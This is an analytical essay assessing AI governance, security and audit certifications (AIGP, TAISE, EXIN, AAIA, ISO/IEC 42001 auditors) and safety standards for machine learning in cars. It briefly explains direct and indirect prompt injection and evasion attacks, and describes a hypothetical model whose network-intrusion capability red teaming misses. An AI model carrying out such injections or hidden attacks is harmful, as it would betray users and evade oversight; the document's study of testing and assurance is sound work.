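Forman promised a review every six months, but IAPP now reviews the syllabus once a year and gives candidates at least 90 days' notice of new content. The first exam, in April 2024, covered seven domains, which IAPP cut to four ten months later.

Some of this was tidying, since several topics overlapped, but the deletions matter more. According to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, the board removed laws and frameworks that nobody had yet adopted, the history of AI, and "content deemed too technical and not tied to governance". It also removed the entire seventh domain, "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns".

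These cuts made the exam easier to defend, because a question about a bill that may never pass has no stable answer and a question about an open concern may have several. But they also moved the exam further from AI safety engineering, which is technical and has many open concerns. IAPP still states on its web page for the exam that the credential shows knowledge of debated issues in AI governance.

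In 2025, the board also left out individual US state laws on AI. It explained in IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) that these laws were piecemeal and could easily overwhelm the rest of the exam. A candidate whose employer had to comply with one of them would have to study it separately.

Version 2.1, in force since February 2, 2026, made smaller changes. IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* lists three: more examples, the word "system" added alongside "model" where it applies, and coverage of AI laws passed since the EU AI Act. One such law, South Korea's AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026, according to Chambers' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*.

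### How much of the exam concerns safety

The current syllabus has four domains, divided into 13 competencies. IAPP sets a minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain:

| Domain | Questions | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | Types of AI, risks, roles, company policies |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Privacy and other existing laws, AI laws, published frameworks |
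| Governing AI development | 21–25 | Design, training data, testing, release, monitoring |
| Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Choice of system, assessment, contracts, monitoring |
| Total | 77–93 | |

The exam has 85 scored questions, exactly midway between the two totals, and 15 unscored ones.

Each competency consists of several performance indicators, which are the tasks and abilities expected of a certified person. Two of these indicators, one for development and one for deployment, have the same wording. The task in both is to conduct periodic checks of a system's performance, reliability and safety, and both mention red teaming, audits and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how).

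IAPP doesn't say how many questions each indicator gets. If the questions for a competency are spread evenly over its indicators, the development indicator gets 1.3 to 1.7 questions, because it is one of six that share 8 to 10. The deployment indicator is one of seven that share 9 to 11, so it gets 1.3 to 1.6. Together they get about three questions out of 77 to 93, and a candidate who got all three wrong would lose about 3.5 percent of the marks. The spread may not be even, so a real exam could have one such question or six.

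This count may be too narrow, since testing, monitoring and shutting down a faulty system also contribute to safety. On the same assumption, adding the indicator on training and testing, the two on continuous monitoring and the one on deactivating a system brings the total to between 7.7 and 9.6 questions, still only about a tenth of the exam. The 2025 version also had an indicator on ARIA, a programme for measuring AI safety at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the current version omits it.

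Alignment gets even less space. "Misalignment with objectives" appears once, listed with bias and complexity as an example of a risk. The indicator that contains it would get one or one and a half questions, which also have to cover harms to individuals, groups and society, so a candidate could pass without knowing any alignment method.

IAPP describes the level of its exam questions using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills in six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. It says the questions mostly test the first four. Evaluating, the fifth, means justifying a decision, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. The syllabus has a competency on the decision to deploy a system, but its indicators cover understanding the business context, the types of model and the ways to install them.

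None of this is a fault in a governance exam, since companies need people who can keep an inventory of AI systems, read a supplier's contract and find out which laws apply. But holding an AIGP does not show that someone has been trained to find out whether an AI system is dangerous.

### Why most of the questions have an answer

Many AIGP answers are defensible because much of the exam's content consists of published texts. The EU AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems into risk categories and lists the high-risk uses. An examiner could describe a company that uses AI to rank job applicants in France and ask which category applies. The answer is high-risk, and if a candidate appealed, the examiner could point to the relevant lines of the Act. Answers about the core functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage) can be checked against the text in the same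 way, whether or not the framework is any good.

Laws and frameworks serve the same purpose in AI governance as building codes do in structural engineering, but the EU AI Act and NIST's framework are too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent. A candidate can use the AI Act to answer the question about the French company, but the Act doesn't establish whether that company's ranking system treats applicants fairly. To determine that, someone has to choose a measure of fairness, test the system and decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

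Some of the legal content is also less settled than it looks. One indicator covers how intellectual property laws limit the use of data for training AI, which is the subject of many lawsuits. A fair exam question on this would have to name a jurisdiction and probably a date.

IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) gives three sample questions. In one, candidates choose what an AI system's input, output and functioning must be for the system to count as explainable, and the only option that fits is "understandable to human beings". In another, they identify the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, which is to understand a system's potential benefits and harms. These questions have clear answers because they test definitions. A candidate can answer the first correctly without being able to tell whether a given explanation of a model's output is true.

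The remaining sample question is more practical. Candidates choose three of five metrics to track for a model in use, such as data drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. There is no partial credit, so a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right, compared with one in four on an ordinary question. Most engineers would agree on the answer, but they would find it harder to agree on how much drift should make a company switch the model off.

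### What a pass leaves open

IAPP says the credential demonstrates that a person "can ensure safety and trust in the development and deployment of ethical AI". That is a much bolder claim than NCEES makes for its engineering exams, and it goes well beyond what 85 scored multiple-choice questions can support.

The AIGP has no prerequisites, so someone who has never worked on an AI system can earn it. IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. Many of the indicators begin with verbs such as "conduct" and "perform", but the exam can only test whether candidates recognise a good description of the task. A pass doesn't show that they could design an evaluation, run it or notice that the result is misleading.

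Keeping the credential isn't very demanding either. The 2024 handbook requires about 20 hours of continuing education every two years, and up to 12 of the 20 credits can come from podcasts and online events. Taking part in red-teaming exercises also earns credits but is optional. The handbook lists three grounds for revoking the credential, all concerning unpaid fees or missing credits.

Outside accreditation would at least show that IAPP runs the exam fairly. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four of its privacy credentials that a US board has accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, and the AIGP isn't one of them. IAPP therefore knows the standard and may well follow much of it for the AIGP, but buyers have to trust IAPP on that.

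### The Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit known for its work on cloud security, launched the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate (TAISE) with Northeastern University in October 2025. *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) describes a $795 package of ten self-paced online modules and two attempts at an exam. TAISE is in practice a certificate of completion, although CSA's announcements sometimes call it a certification. CSA doesn't sell the exam separately.

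The exam has 60 multiple-choice questions, six on each of ten modules, and candidates need 80 percent, or 48 correct answers, to pass. A candidate can therefore miss every question on two modules and still pass. Someone who knows the answers to 75 percent of a large pool of questions has a 23 percent chance of scoring at least 48 on a random selection. A second attempt on a different selection raises their overall chance of passing to 41 percent.

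A more serious weakness is that candidates take the exam unsupervised, so CSA can't know whether the candidate, a colleague or a chatbot chose the answers. AIGP candidates sit at a test centre or have a supervisor watch them online. The CSA exam is also open-book, but that is fine in itself, and engineers took the software licensing exam that way.

Theimer lists six of the topics in the course:

- generative AI architecture and design
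- AI use cases and ethical implications
- the model lifecycle and a taxonomy of threats
- governance, risk management and compliance
- data security and privacy
- cloud security and incident response

CSA's *Why We're Launching a Trusted AI Safety Knowledge Certification Program* (Schorr, 2025) distinguishes AI safety, which makes systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values, from AI security, which protects them from attacks, misuse and unauthorised access. By those definitions, data security and cloud security are security topics, and so, probably, is most of the taxonomy of threats. Governance serves both purposes, architecture is background, and only the ethics topic falls mainly under safety. None of the six topics is about measuring how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, or about changing that behaviour through training.

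The frameworks in the course fit the same pattern. Candidates study NIST's risk framework, ISO standards, CSA's own list of security controls for AI, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems. Theimer calls TAISE an "AI security training and certificate program", which describes it better than its title does. The course may be useful to a security manager whose company has just bought a chatbot. But seeing "Trusted AI Safety Expert" on a CV could easily lead someone who needs a frontier model evaluated to hire the wrong person.

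### EXIN and the OWASP AI Exchange

The AI Security Professional certificate from the Dutch exam institute EXIN covers a similar subject and has a more accurate name. EXIN's *The AI Security Certification that the market will ask for* gives September 2026 as the launch date. The exam has 40 questions in 90 minutes, and the pass mark is 65 percent, or 26 correct answers. With so few questions, luck has a large influence on the score. For a candidate who knows 65 percent of the material, the standard deviation is 7.5 percentage points.

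EXIN's exam is based on the AI Exchange, a free online guide of more than 200 pages run by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. EXIN says that over 165 security practitioners, AI engineers and governance specialists maintain the guide, and that it has contributed more than 40 pages to security guidance for the EU AI Act. The AI Exchange is much closer to SWEBOK than IAPP's syllabus is, because it contains the knowledge itself and people from different organisations contribute to it. IAPP scheduled the launch of its AIGP textbook for October 8, 2026, two and a half years after the first exam, according to IAPP's *The Book Launch Break*.

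EXIN is less independent of its source than this may suggest. Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange, designed the EXIN course and co-edits the EU security standard. He is evidently an expert, but because he shaped the guide, the course and the standard, their agreement doesn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

The Trusted AI Safety Expert exam covers six domains, from organising a security programme to privacy law, and one of them is about testing. Candidates should know how red teaming differs from conventional security testing, and how to run it from planning through to checking that the fixes work. They should also be able to tell direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect one, an attacker hides the instructions in a web page or document that the model reads later. The testing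 material has much more to do with engineering than most of the AIGP does.

EXIN also says its questions describe a system and a threat, and candidates must choose the right decision. Its example is that evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model, call for different precautions in fraud detection than in medical diagnosis. This is sensible to test, and experts would probably agree that the precautions should differ, but they may not agree on which are enough. EXIN's syllabus includes a seven-layer defence against prompt injection, so an examiner can ask what the layers are and where each belongs. Whether they would stop a determined attacker has to be tested, and the result may change with the next model.

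AI safety also covers harm that involves no attacker. A model can give dangerous advice to an honest user, or pursue a task in ways its developers never wanted. EXIN's syllabus touches on this in its material on human oversight and on limiting what an AI agent can do, but a security exam naturally starts with the threat of attack.

### Scoring the syllabuses on the four tests

All three syllabuses include ISO standards. The AIGP and TAISE both use NIST's framework, and the AIGP and EXIN's exam both cover the EU AI Act. Otherwise, each issuer chooses its own documents, and two of them favour one that they or their course designer produced. Some variation is expected because the exams are for somewhat different jobs. But the overlap consists mostly of famous documents, which issuers can agree are important without agreeing on good practice.

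IAPP's own *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) found no clear best practice for building or organising an AI governance team. It drew on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, along with seven company case studies. Privacy departments had the main responsibility in 22 percent of cases, legal and compliance departments in another 22 percent, and IT in 17 percent. Yet the AIGP tests how to define roles and responsibilities for AI governance. Its syllabus requires candidates to distinguish approaches by company size, industry and tolerance for risk, which is probably the most that anyone can examine at present.

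Brenda Leong, who edited the AIGP curriculum, said in 2023 that not much applied across the whole of AI, but that there was enough in common to need attention. That seems about right for the agreed content, which includes the laws and main frameworks but few of the methods for organising the work.

The AIGP meets the criterion of defensible answers for most of its content, for the reasons given above. TAISE and EXIN's exam should meet it for definitions, named threats and published frameworks. All three are weak on questions about whether a safeguard is good enough.

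Nobody has good evidence that this knowledge makes AI systems safer. The issuers' descriptions of their exams cite no study linking a pass to fewer or less serious incidents. The closest evidence is from Sentinella and colleagues, who found that 67 percent of respondents whose privacy department led on AI governance were confident of complying with the EU AI Act, a significantly higher share than among other respondents. But this finding concerns who leads the work, and it measures confidence rather than compliance or safety. A useful study would follow organisations with and without certified staff, count the harmful failures in their AI systems, and account for careful organisations being more likely to pay for certification.

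The AIGP passes the test on lasting content partly because its revision cycle is short. IAPP typically updates 10 to 15 percent of each version of the exam every year. If it replaced questions at random at that rate, 44 to 59 percent of today's questions would remain after five years, which is roughly how often NCEES revises its specifications. Some replacements are only meant to retire old questions, so the turnover overstates how quickly the knowledge goes out of date. But the 2025 revision dropped an entire domain and merged others before the exam was a year old.

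Frequent revision keeps the exam current but does less for people who have already passed. Somebody certified in April 2024 studied the seven-domain syllabus and can renew without another exam. This is tolerable for law, because lawyers also qualify once and then keep up, but it is riskier in AI security. EXIN argues that older security certifications left out threats such as prompt injection because those threats didn't exist in their current form when the exams were written, and its own exam could easily become outdated in the same way.

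### The case for starting early

The issuers know that the field is young but argue for offering certificates now. J. Trevor Hughes, IAPP's president, told Tech Brew (2023) that risk frameworks, research centres and an AI bill of rights mean nothing without people inside organisations. IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* says that early investment in a professional workforce has proved worthwhile in the past. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, sees certification as a way to establish a common level of competence in line with best practice, standards and coming regulations.

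On its web page, EXIN answers the question of whether its exam is "too new to matter". It concedes that employers don't yet recognise the credential as they do older ones, but says they are already hiring people with the skills. Schorr makes a similar case for TAISE, arguing that most organisations in a CSA survey were already using AI products and so already faced the risks.

There are good reasons to train people now. Companies have to obey the EU AI Act whether or not AI governance is a mature profession, and a course with a decent exam is better than leaving each compliance officer to work it out alone. Of the 671 organisations in IAPP's survey, only 10 expected to need no more AI governance staff in the next year. Strong claims about what the credential proves are harder to justify. An issuer could start early and claim only that holders know the main laws and frameworks as of a certain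 date, but all three issuers have a financial interest in claiming more.

Kaner worried that SWEBOK, as an official text, could turn poor methods into a legal standard. The AIGP exam adds little risk of that kind, because a holder who follows the syllabus is mostly following laws that already bind the company. A list of recommended defences against prompt injection carries more of that risk, because somebody may soon find a better defence.

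Titles could also mislead officials. When California starts to register AI auditors in 2029, applicants will have to list the certifications they hold. The "Trusted AI Safety Expert" exam is unsupervised and mostly about security and governance, but an official without technical training may reasonably assume from the title that the holder has shown they can test whether an AI system is safe.

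## AI auditor certificates: AAIA and ISO/IEC 42001

Auditor credentials have a stronger claim to settled content than most AI certificates, because auditing is an old trade with well-known rules. An auditor collects evidence, compares it with a stated criterion and gives an opinion on whether the two agree. An audit can therefore be no more settled than its criterion. If a rule requires a company to inspect its fire extinguishers every year, any two competent auditors who read the inspection records will agree on whether it complied, but without a rule they could easily disagree about whether the building is safe.

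### ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit exam

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals with more than 185,000 members, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certification in 2025. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam has 90 questions in three domains:

| Domain | Share | Questions (approx.) | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk | 33% | 30 | Policies, risk management, privacy, ethics, regulations |
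| AI operations | 46% | 41 | Data, development, change management, supervision, testing, threats, incidents |
| AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | 19 | Planning, sampling, evidence, data analysis, reports |

Testing techniques are one of seven parts of the second domain. If ISACA spreads that domain's questions evenly across its parts, about six of the exam's 90 questions would cover testing techniques, and a candidate who missed them all could still answer 93 percent of the exam correctly. Threats and vulnerabilities would also get about six questions, as would the supervision of a system's outputs and decisions. The third domain also has a part on audit testing, but it is grouped with sampling and covers an auditor's ordinary work of checking records and controls.

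ISACA also publishes 23 tasks that the exam supports. Of these, 21 begin with "Evaluate", while most AIGP questions don't require evaluation. But in 11 of the 23 tasks, the auditor evaluates an organisation's policy, programme or division of responsibility, such as its change management or its AI awareness training for staff. The task closest to testing a model is to assess whether algorithms and models fit the company's own goals, policies and procedures. A model could pass that check and still give usable help with a weapon if the company's policies didn't mention weapons.

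ISACA's candidate guide describes a well-run exam. Candidates have 150 minutes under supervision, and every question has four options and one best answer. The passing score is 450 on a scale from 200 to 800, and only the total counts. ISACA can revoke the credential for breaches of its code of ethics, which is a better safeguard than the AIGP handbook's rules on fees and missing credits. The guide lists four older ISACA certifications as accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, but not the AAIA.

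ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* explains that candidates must already hold an audit or accounting credential. ISACA accepts anyone with its own Certified Information Systems Auditor credential. It also accepts certified internal auditors and several kinds of chartered or certified public accountant, provided they work in IT audit or IT advice. Candidates don't need experience testing AI models, and even five years of testing frontier models wouldn't qualify an engineer who lacks one of these credentials.

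ISACA has a good reason for this, because independence, sampling and the handling of evidence take years to learn, and a 90-question exam couldn't replace that experience. But it means the AAIA adds AI topics to an existing profession. Most of its agreed content comes from auditing, so it isn't evidence that AI safety engineering has agreed content of its own.

ISACA's other AI credentials also build on existing ones. Advanced in AI Security Management is for people with an established credential in information security. According to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*, Advanced in AI Risk requires experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 existing certifications. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that ISACA was accepting applications for a trial version of an AI governance certification. ISACA plans to launch the certification in early 2027,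 which will give the AIGP a large competitor.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The AAIA covers AI auditing in general. Other auditors specialise in auditing against one standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for an organisation's processes, not its product's performance. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it.

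iTeh Standards' *Information technology* summarises the main clauses. A firm must assess the impact of its AI systems on matters such as safety and fairness, provide competent staff and resources, control its operations, monitor and measure the results, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex adds 38 controls, which are specific measures such as rules for data or suppliers. The firm records the ones that apply to it in a document called the statement of applicability.

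The control most relevant to safety engineering is A.6.2.4, which covers verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose). According to *A.6.2.4*, a paraphrase by the compliance software vendor Cyberday, the firm must document its testing procedures and specify how and when it will use them. These requirements leave the choice of tests largely to the firm.

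That affects what an auditor can conclude, because under the general rules for certifying management systems, the audit criteria are the standard and the client's own processes and documents. A cautious firm that breaks its strict testing procedure once has failed to meet its criterion, while a careless firm with a weak procedure may always meet its own. The auditor can object that the weak procedure doesn't match the firm's risks, but would need evidence.

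### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

Companies get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from certification bodies, which are usually private firms, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Until 2025, the certifiers had no international rules specific to AI. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes standards and certifies companies, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reported that hundreds of UK firms were offering AI assurance services, and that many of them also developed AI.

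ISO (2025) answered with ISO/IEC 42006, a 31-page supplement to the general rules for certification bodies. ISO sells the text, but India's accreditation board reproduces many of its clauses in a public checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certification body must select auditors who have:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
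- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits, within the last five years
- current knowledge, which they maintain through further training and audits

The ten days can come from audits of other management systems, such as those for quality or information security. Someone with three years in data protection, one year on a chatbot project and a few quality audits could therefore qualify after a three-day course, if the certification body judged their knowledge sufficient.

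The knowledge requirements are broader. Every member of the team must know ISO/IEC 42001, the standard vocabulary of AI, the stages of an AI system's life cycle and the client's line of business. Together, the members must also know about machine learning methods, risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias. They must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. But the competence clauses don't require anyone on the team to have designed or run a model evaluation.

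ISO/IEC 42006 has a table of the knowledge that each role needs, but the certification body must define "the criteria and depth" for each entry. Two certification bodies could therefore both comply yet require very different levels of machine learning knowledge from their auditors.

Another difficulty for an exam is that ISO/IEC 42006 treats competence as belonging to a team. According to a note in the standard, one person may not have all the skills, so certifiers typically assemble a team that does. An exam tests one person at a time. It could still test what every member must know, but a pass would be little evidence that the team includes someone who understands the client's models.

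A team leader normally needs experience in audits under an auditor who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because a new credential starts without experienced auditors, three information security audits can replace those three for up to two years after the year of publication. This is practical, but the first people to lead AI audits and train their successors may have learned the work in another field.

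### Lead auditor exams

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certification bodies to show that their auditors have "recognized AIMS-specific qualifications" (AIMS stands for AI management system), but the clause doesn't name any. Training companies supply them, mostly under the title of ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor.

The exams differ a good deal in length. Certiprof, a certification company founded in the US, offers 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes and calls this "rigorous". PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* describes 80 questions with a pass mark of 70 percent, and its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* brochure allows three hours for the exam, at the end of a five-day course. BSI's course takes seven days. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Lead Auditor exam* page lists 62 questions in 130 minutes with a pass mark of 70 percent, but its *ISO 42001 Lead Auditor Success Kit* lists 40 questions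 in 90 minutes with a pass mark of 65 percent. One of the two is presumably out of date, but a buyer can't easily tell which.

The content varies as much as the length. PECB devotes 60 of its 80 questions, or 75 percent, to auditing, while GSDC's study kit gives audit method and execution 29 percent of the exam. The kit gives 20 percent to the annex of controls alone, twice the share that PECB gives to all the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, including the annexes. Two people with the same job title could have passed quite different tests on the same standard.

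PECB's exam is the most fully documented of these. PECB holds accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 from three accreditation bodies and says that its lead auditor scheme complies with the standard. The exam has 80 questions with three options each, and the pass mark is 56. A candidate who knows 44 answers and guesses the other 36 would score 56 on average. The exam is open-book, and candidates may use PECB's course materials. PECB also tells candidates in its handbook that attending the course "can significantly increase their chances of successfully passing the exam". This seems to conflict with the draft of the new ISO/IEC 17024, under which a certifier may not suggest that its own course makes certification easier.

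The five sample questions test knowledge of audit procedure, and with a few words changed they would work equally well for a food safety system. In the scenario, a team of auditors visits an AI company for the first stage of an audit, finds documents without version numbers or approval dates, and reports its conclusions orally. One question is whether the team handled the report correctly. It didn't, and an examiner could cite the clause in ISO/IEC 42006 that requires a written report at that stage. The other four questions are about the location of the audit, the category of the finding, the preparation for the next stage and the order in which the team read the documents.

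This makes the questions defensible and lasting. The general rules for certifying management systems date from 2015, and certifiers still use them. *Information technology* (iTeh Standards, 2026) indicates that a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 came out in 2026 with the 2023 text. But the stability comes from the audit procedure. The 44 questions that PECB assigns to evaluation all belong to three domains on auditing. The 20 questions on AI and on the standard's requirements test only comprehension, application and analysis.

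PECB relies on work experience for the rest. The same exam leads to four credentials, from provisional auditor, which requires no experience, to senior lead auditor, which requires ten years of work experience, seven of them in AI management, and 1,000 hours of audit activities. ISO/IEC 42001 is less than three years old, so applicants for senior lead auditor must have gained more than four of those seven years before the standard was published.

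### A red-teaming procedure that misses a dangerous capability

Suppose a firm sells a general-purpose model and has a written procedure for red teaming. Before each release, two trained testers spend ten days trying to get harmful answers out of the model in a chat window. They log every attempt, and the head of safety signs the release if fewer than 1 percent succeed. The firm follows the procedure exactly. But the testers never connect the model to a command line, and nobody at the firm knows that the model can break into a company's network when it has one.

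An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors would read the firm's policies, risk assessment and testing procedure to see whether it had documented what the standard requires. In the second, they would check that the firm follows its own rules. Under NABCB's checklist, an audit must include interviews, observation, and the review of documents and records. The auditors might talk to the testers, look at their training records and check that each release in a sample has a complete log and a signature. They would find everything in order, and the firm would get its certificate.

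The audit could catch several other failures. If the firm had skipped the red teaming for one release to meet a deadline, the auditors would probably find out from the missing log. They should also notice if the firm's risk assessment listed hacking as a serious risk but the red-teaming procedure didn't cover it. Finding such gaps would be valuable, because a firm under commercial pressure can easily let them grow. If criminals later used the model to attack a network, the auditors could check at their next yearly visit that the firm had investigated and changed its procedure.

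Somebody has to give the model a command line and see what it does to find the missing capability in advance. The audit rules don't forbid this, because the three methods are only a minimum. The auditors must also judge whether the management system is effective, so an auditor who knew the subject could ask why the testers used only a chat window. But a formal finding has to cite a specific requirement, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice of tests to the firm. The auditors may point out an opportunity for improvement, but they aren't allowed to recommend a specific solution.

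An exam writer could get two questions out of this case. The first is whether a missing signature on one of the logs is a nonconformity, and every trained auditor would say yes. The second is whether ten days in a chat window are enough. Auditors have nothing to compare that evidence with, and professional model testers disagree about such things themselves. A separate ISO/IEC series on AI testing may eventually help, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* lists a part on red teaming. Auditors could then compare the firm's procedure with something the firm didn't write.

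Certifiers distinguish auditing a process from testing a system, and they charge for them separately. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three services that BSI added to its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in October 2026. One of them tests a finished application built on a language model, such as a chatbot, and can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality. None of those measures would reveal that a model can break into networks.

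ISO/IEC 42006 also requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and every audit report to explain that the auditors saw only a sample of the available information. Customers who see only a logo on a website will read neither statement. BSI's evidence for the value of outside checks is a survey in which 67 percent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after an external organisation had validated them. The survey result gives firms a reason to buy a certificate, but it doesn't show that certified firms cause less harm.

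### How far the comparison with financial audit holds

A defender of these certificates could reply that financial auditors also certify process and judgement. They look at how a company controls its spending, check a sample of transactions rather than every one, and give an opinion on accounts that contain many estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad. Their opinions are sometimes badly wrong, as at Enron. Yet accountancy has licensing exams, and few people think it lacks a body of knowledge.

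Much of this is right, because an auditor of AI can learn to take a sample, stay independent and write a finding that the evidence supports, and an examiner can test all three skills. PECB has also borrowed the vocabulary of auditing, and its candidates must know about materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), reasonable assurance (a high level of confidence, short of a guarantee) and three kinds of risk.

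The three risks show where the comparison fails. Inherent risk is the chance that something is seriously wrong before anyone checks, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. In the textbook model, the chance that an error survives is the product of the three. If inherent risk were 40 percent and control risk 50 percent, there would be a 20 percent chance that a serious error exists and gets past the company's controls. To reduce the chance that such an error also gets past the auditor to 5 percent overall, the auditor's tests would need a 75 percent chance of catching it.

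Financial auditors do this by testing the accounts directly, for example by counting the stock and asking the bank to confirm the balance. In the red-teaming example, the auditors check only the company's controls. That helps them judge whether the control risk is 50 percent, but their detection risk for a capability that the company's procedure missed is close to 100 percent, so the 20 percent does not change. In practice, nobody could reliably estimate the inherent risk of a new model either.

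Financial auditors also have better criteria to audit against. Accounting standards specify in detail how to value stock or recognise a sale, and auditors can express materiality in money. Their estimates can also be checked against outcomes fairly soon, such as whether borrowers repay the bank. A dangerous AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement, and it may stay hidden until someone uses it.

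An AI auditor could run tests on the model, much as a financial auditor counts stock. Most auditors would need help with this, and the certification rules allow technical experts to join the team, provided they work under an auditor's direction and don't act as auditors. The person most likely to find the missed capability could therefore take part without an auditor's certificate, but the auditor directing them may never have tested a model.

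## Machine learning in safety-critical products

Engineers who design car brakes, autopilots and infusion pumps have to show that the product itself is safe, which takes much more than an audit of the company's processes. They developed methods for this over several decades, and some of them now apply those methods to machine learning. This should be the part of AI safety engineering most likely to have enough settled content for an exam. Its whole subject is the special knowledge that safety-critical systems need, which SWEBOK left out.

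### Functional safety and learned components

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its control systems working correctly or failing harmlessly. The work begins with a hazard analysis. For an automatic emergency brake, the hazards include not braking for a pedestrian and braking hard on a motorway for no reason. Engineers then rate each hazard. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent an accident. The engineers then write a specification and verify that the product meets every item in it.

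Much of this would suit an exam. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 requires independent safety mechanisms with sufficient diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that a mechanism detects. If a part develops 200 dangerous faults per billion hours of use and a mechanism detects 99 percent of them, every competent candidate would calculate that two per billion hours go undetected.

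But a neural network can overlook a pedestrian in the rain even when every part of the car works. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers accidents like this, in which a system works as designed but not well enough to be safe. Neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), although carmakers use them to recognise objects in camera images.

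The deeper difficulty is that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, so developers collect labelled images and let the network learn from them. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) acknowledge the appeal of leaving requirements implicit in the data, but point out that doing so is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people want the component to do and the explicit requirements that engineers test it against. Learned models are also harder to repair. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, but it is difficult to tell how to change a learned model so that it passes.

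In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

### What engineers have written down

McDermid, Hawkins and their colleagues work at the University of York, whose Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes an online guide called the *Body of Knowledge*. It covers the assurance of robots and autonomous systems in 67 topics, grouped into four areas: defining the required behaviour, implementing it, controlling deviations from it, and getting approval to operate. The guide links to guidance from projects in social care, manufacturing, healthcare, aviation and the car industry.

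York's guide is much closer to a body of knowledge than IAPP's syllabus, because it explains how to do the work. It has two weaknesses. Its guidance comes from the staff, fellows and demonstration projects of a single research programme, whereas SWEBOK's editors took comments from hundreds of outsiders. Its structure also dates from July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

The international standards bodies started later. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three arrangements:

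- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that decides when to brake
- a conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

TR 5469 is a technical report, and exida, a functional safety consultancy, notes that it contains no requirements. An examiner could therefore ask about its contents, but not whether a product complies with it. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, closed in April 2026.

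Road vehicles already have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, a 172-page publicly available specification released in December 2024. ISO can publish this type of document more quickly and with less consensus than a full standard. Car engineers use it together with ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies both to a component that estimates a battery's remaining charge, using ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI system and its models and ISO 26262 for the rest. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources for the AI system's safety requirements, including a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses and any shortcomings that appear in operation.

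ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is less settled than its length suggests. According to its scope statement, it doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company that helped develop it, tells customers that the requirements "are not always clearly defined". The company sells workshops on the standard, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but it would be unlikely to say this if the requirements were clear. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication, and has abandoned two proposed projects to replace it.

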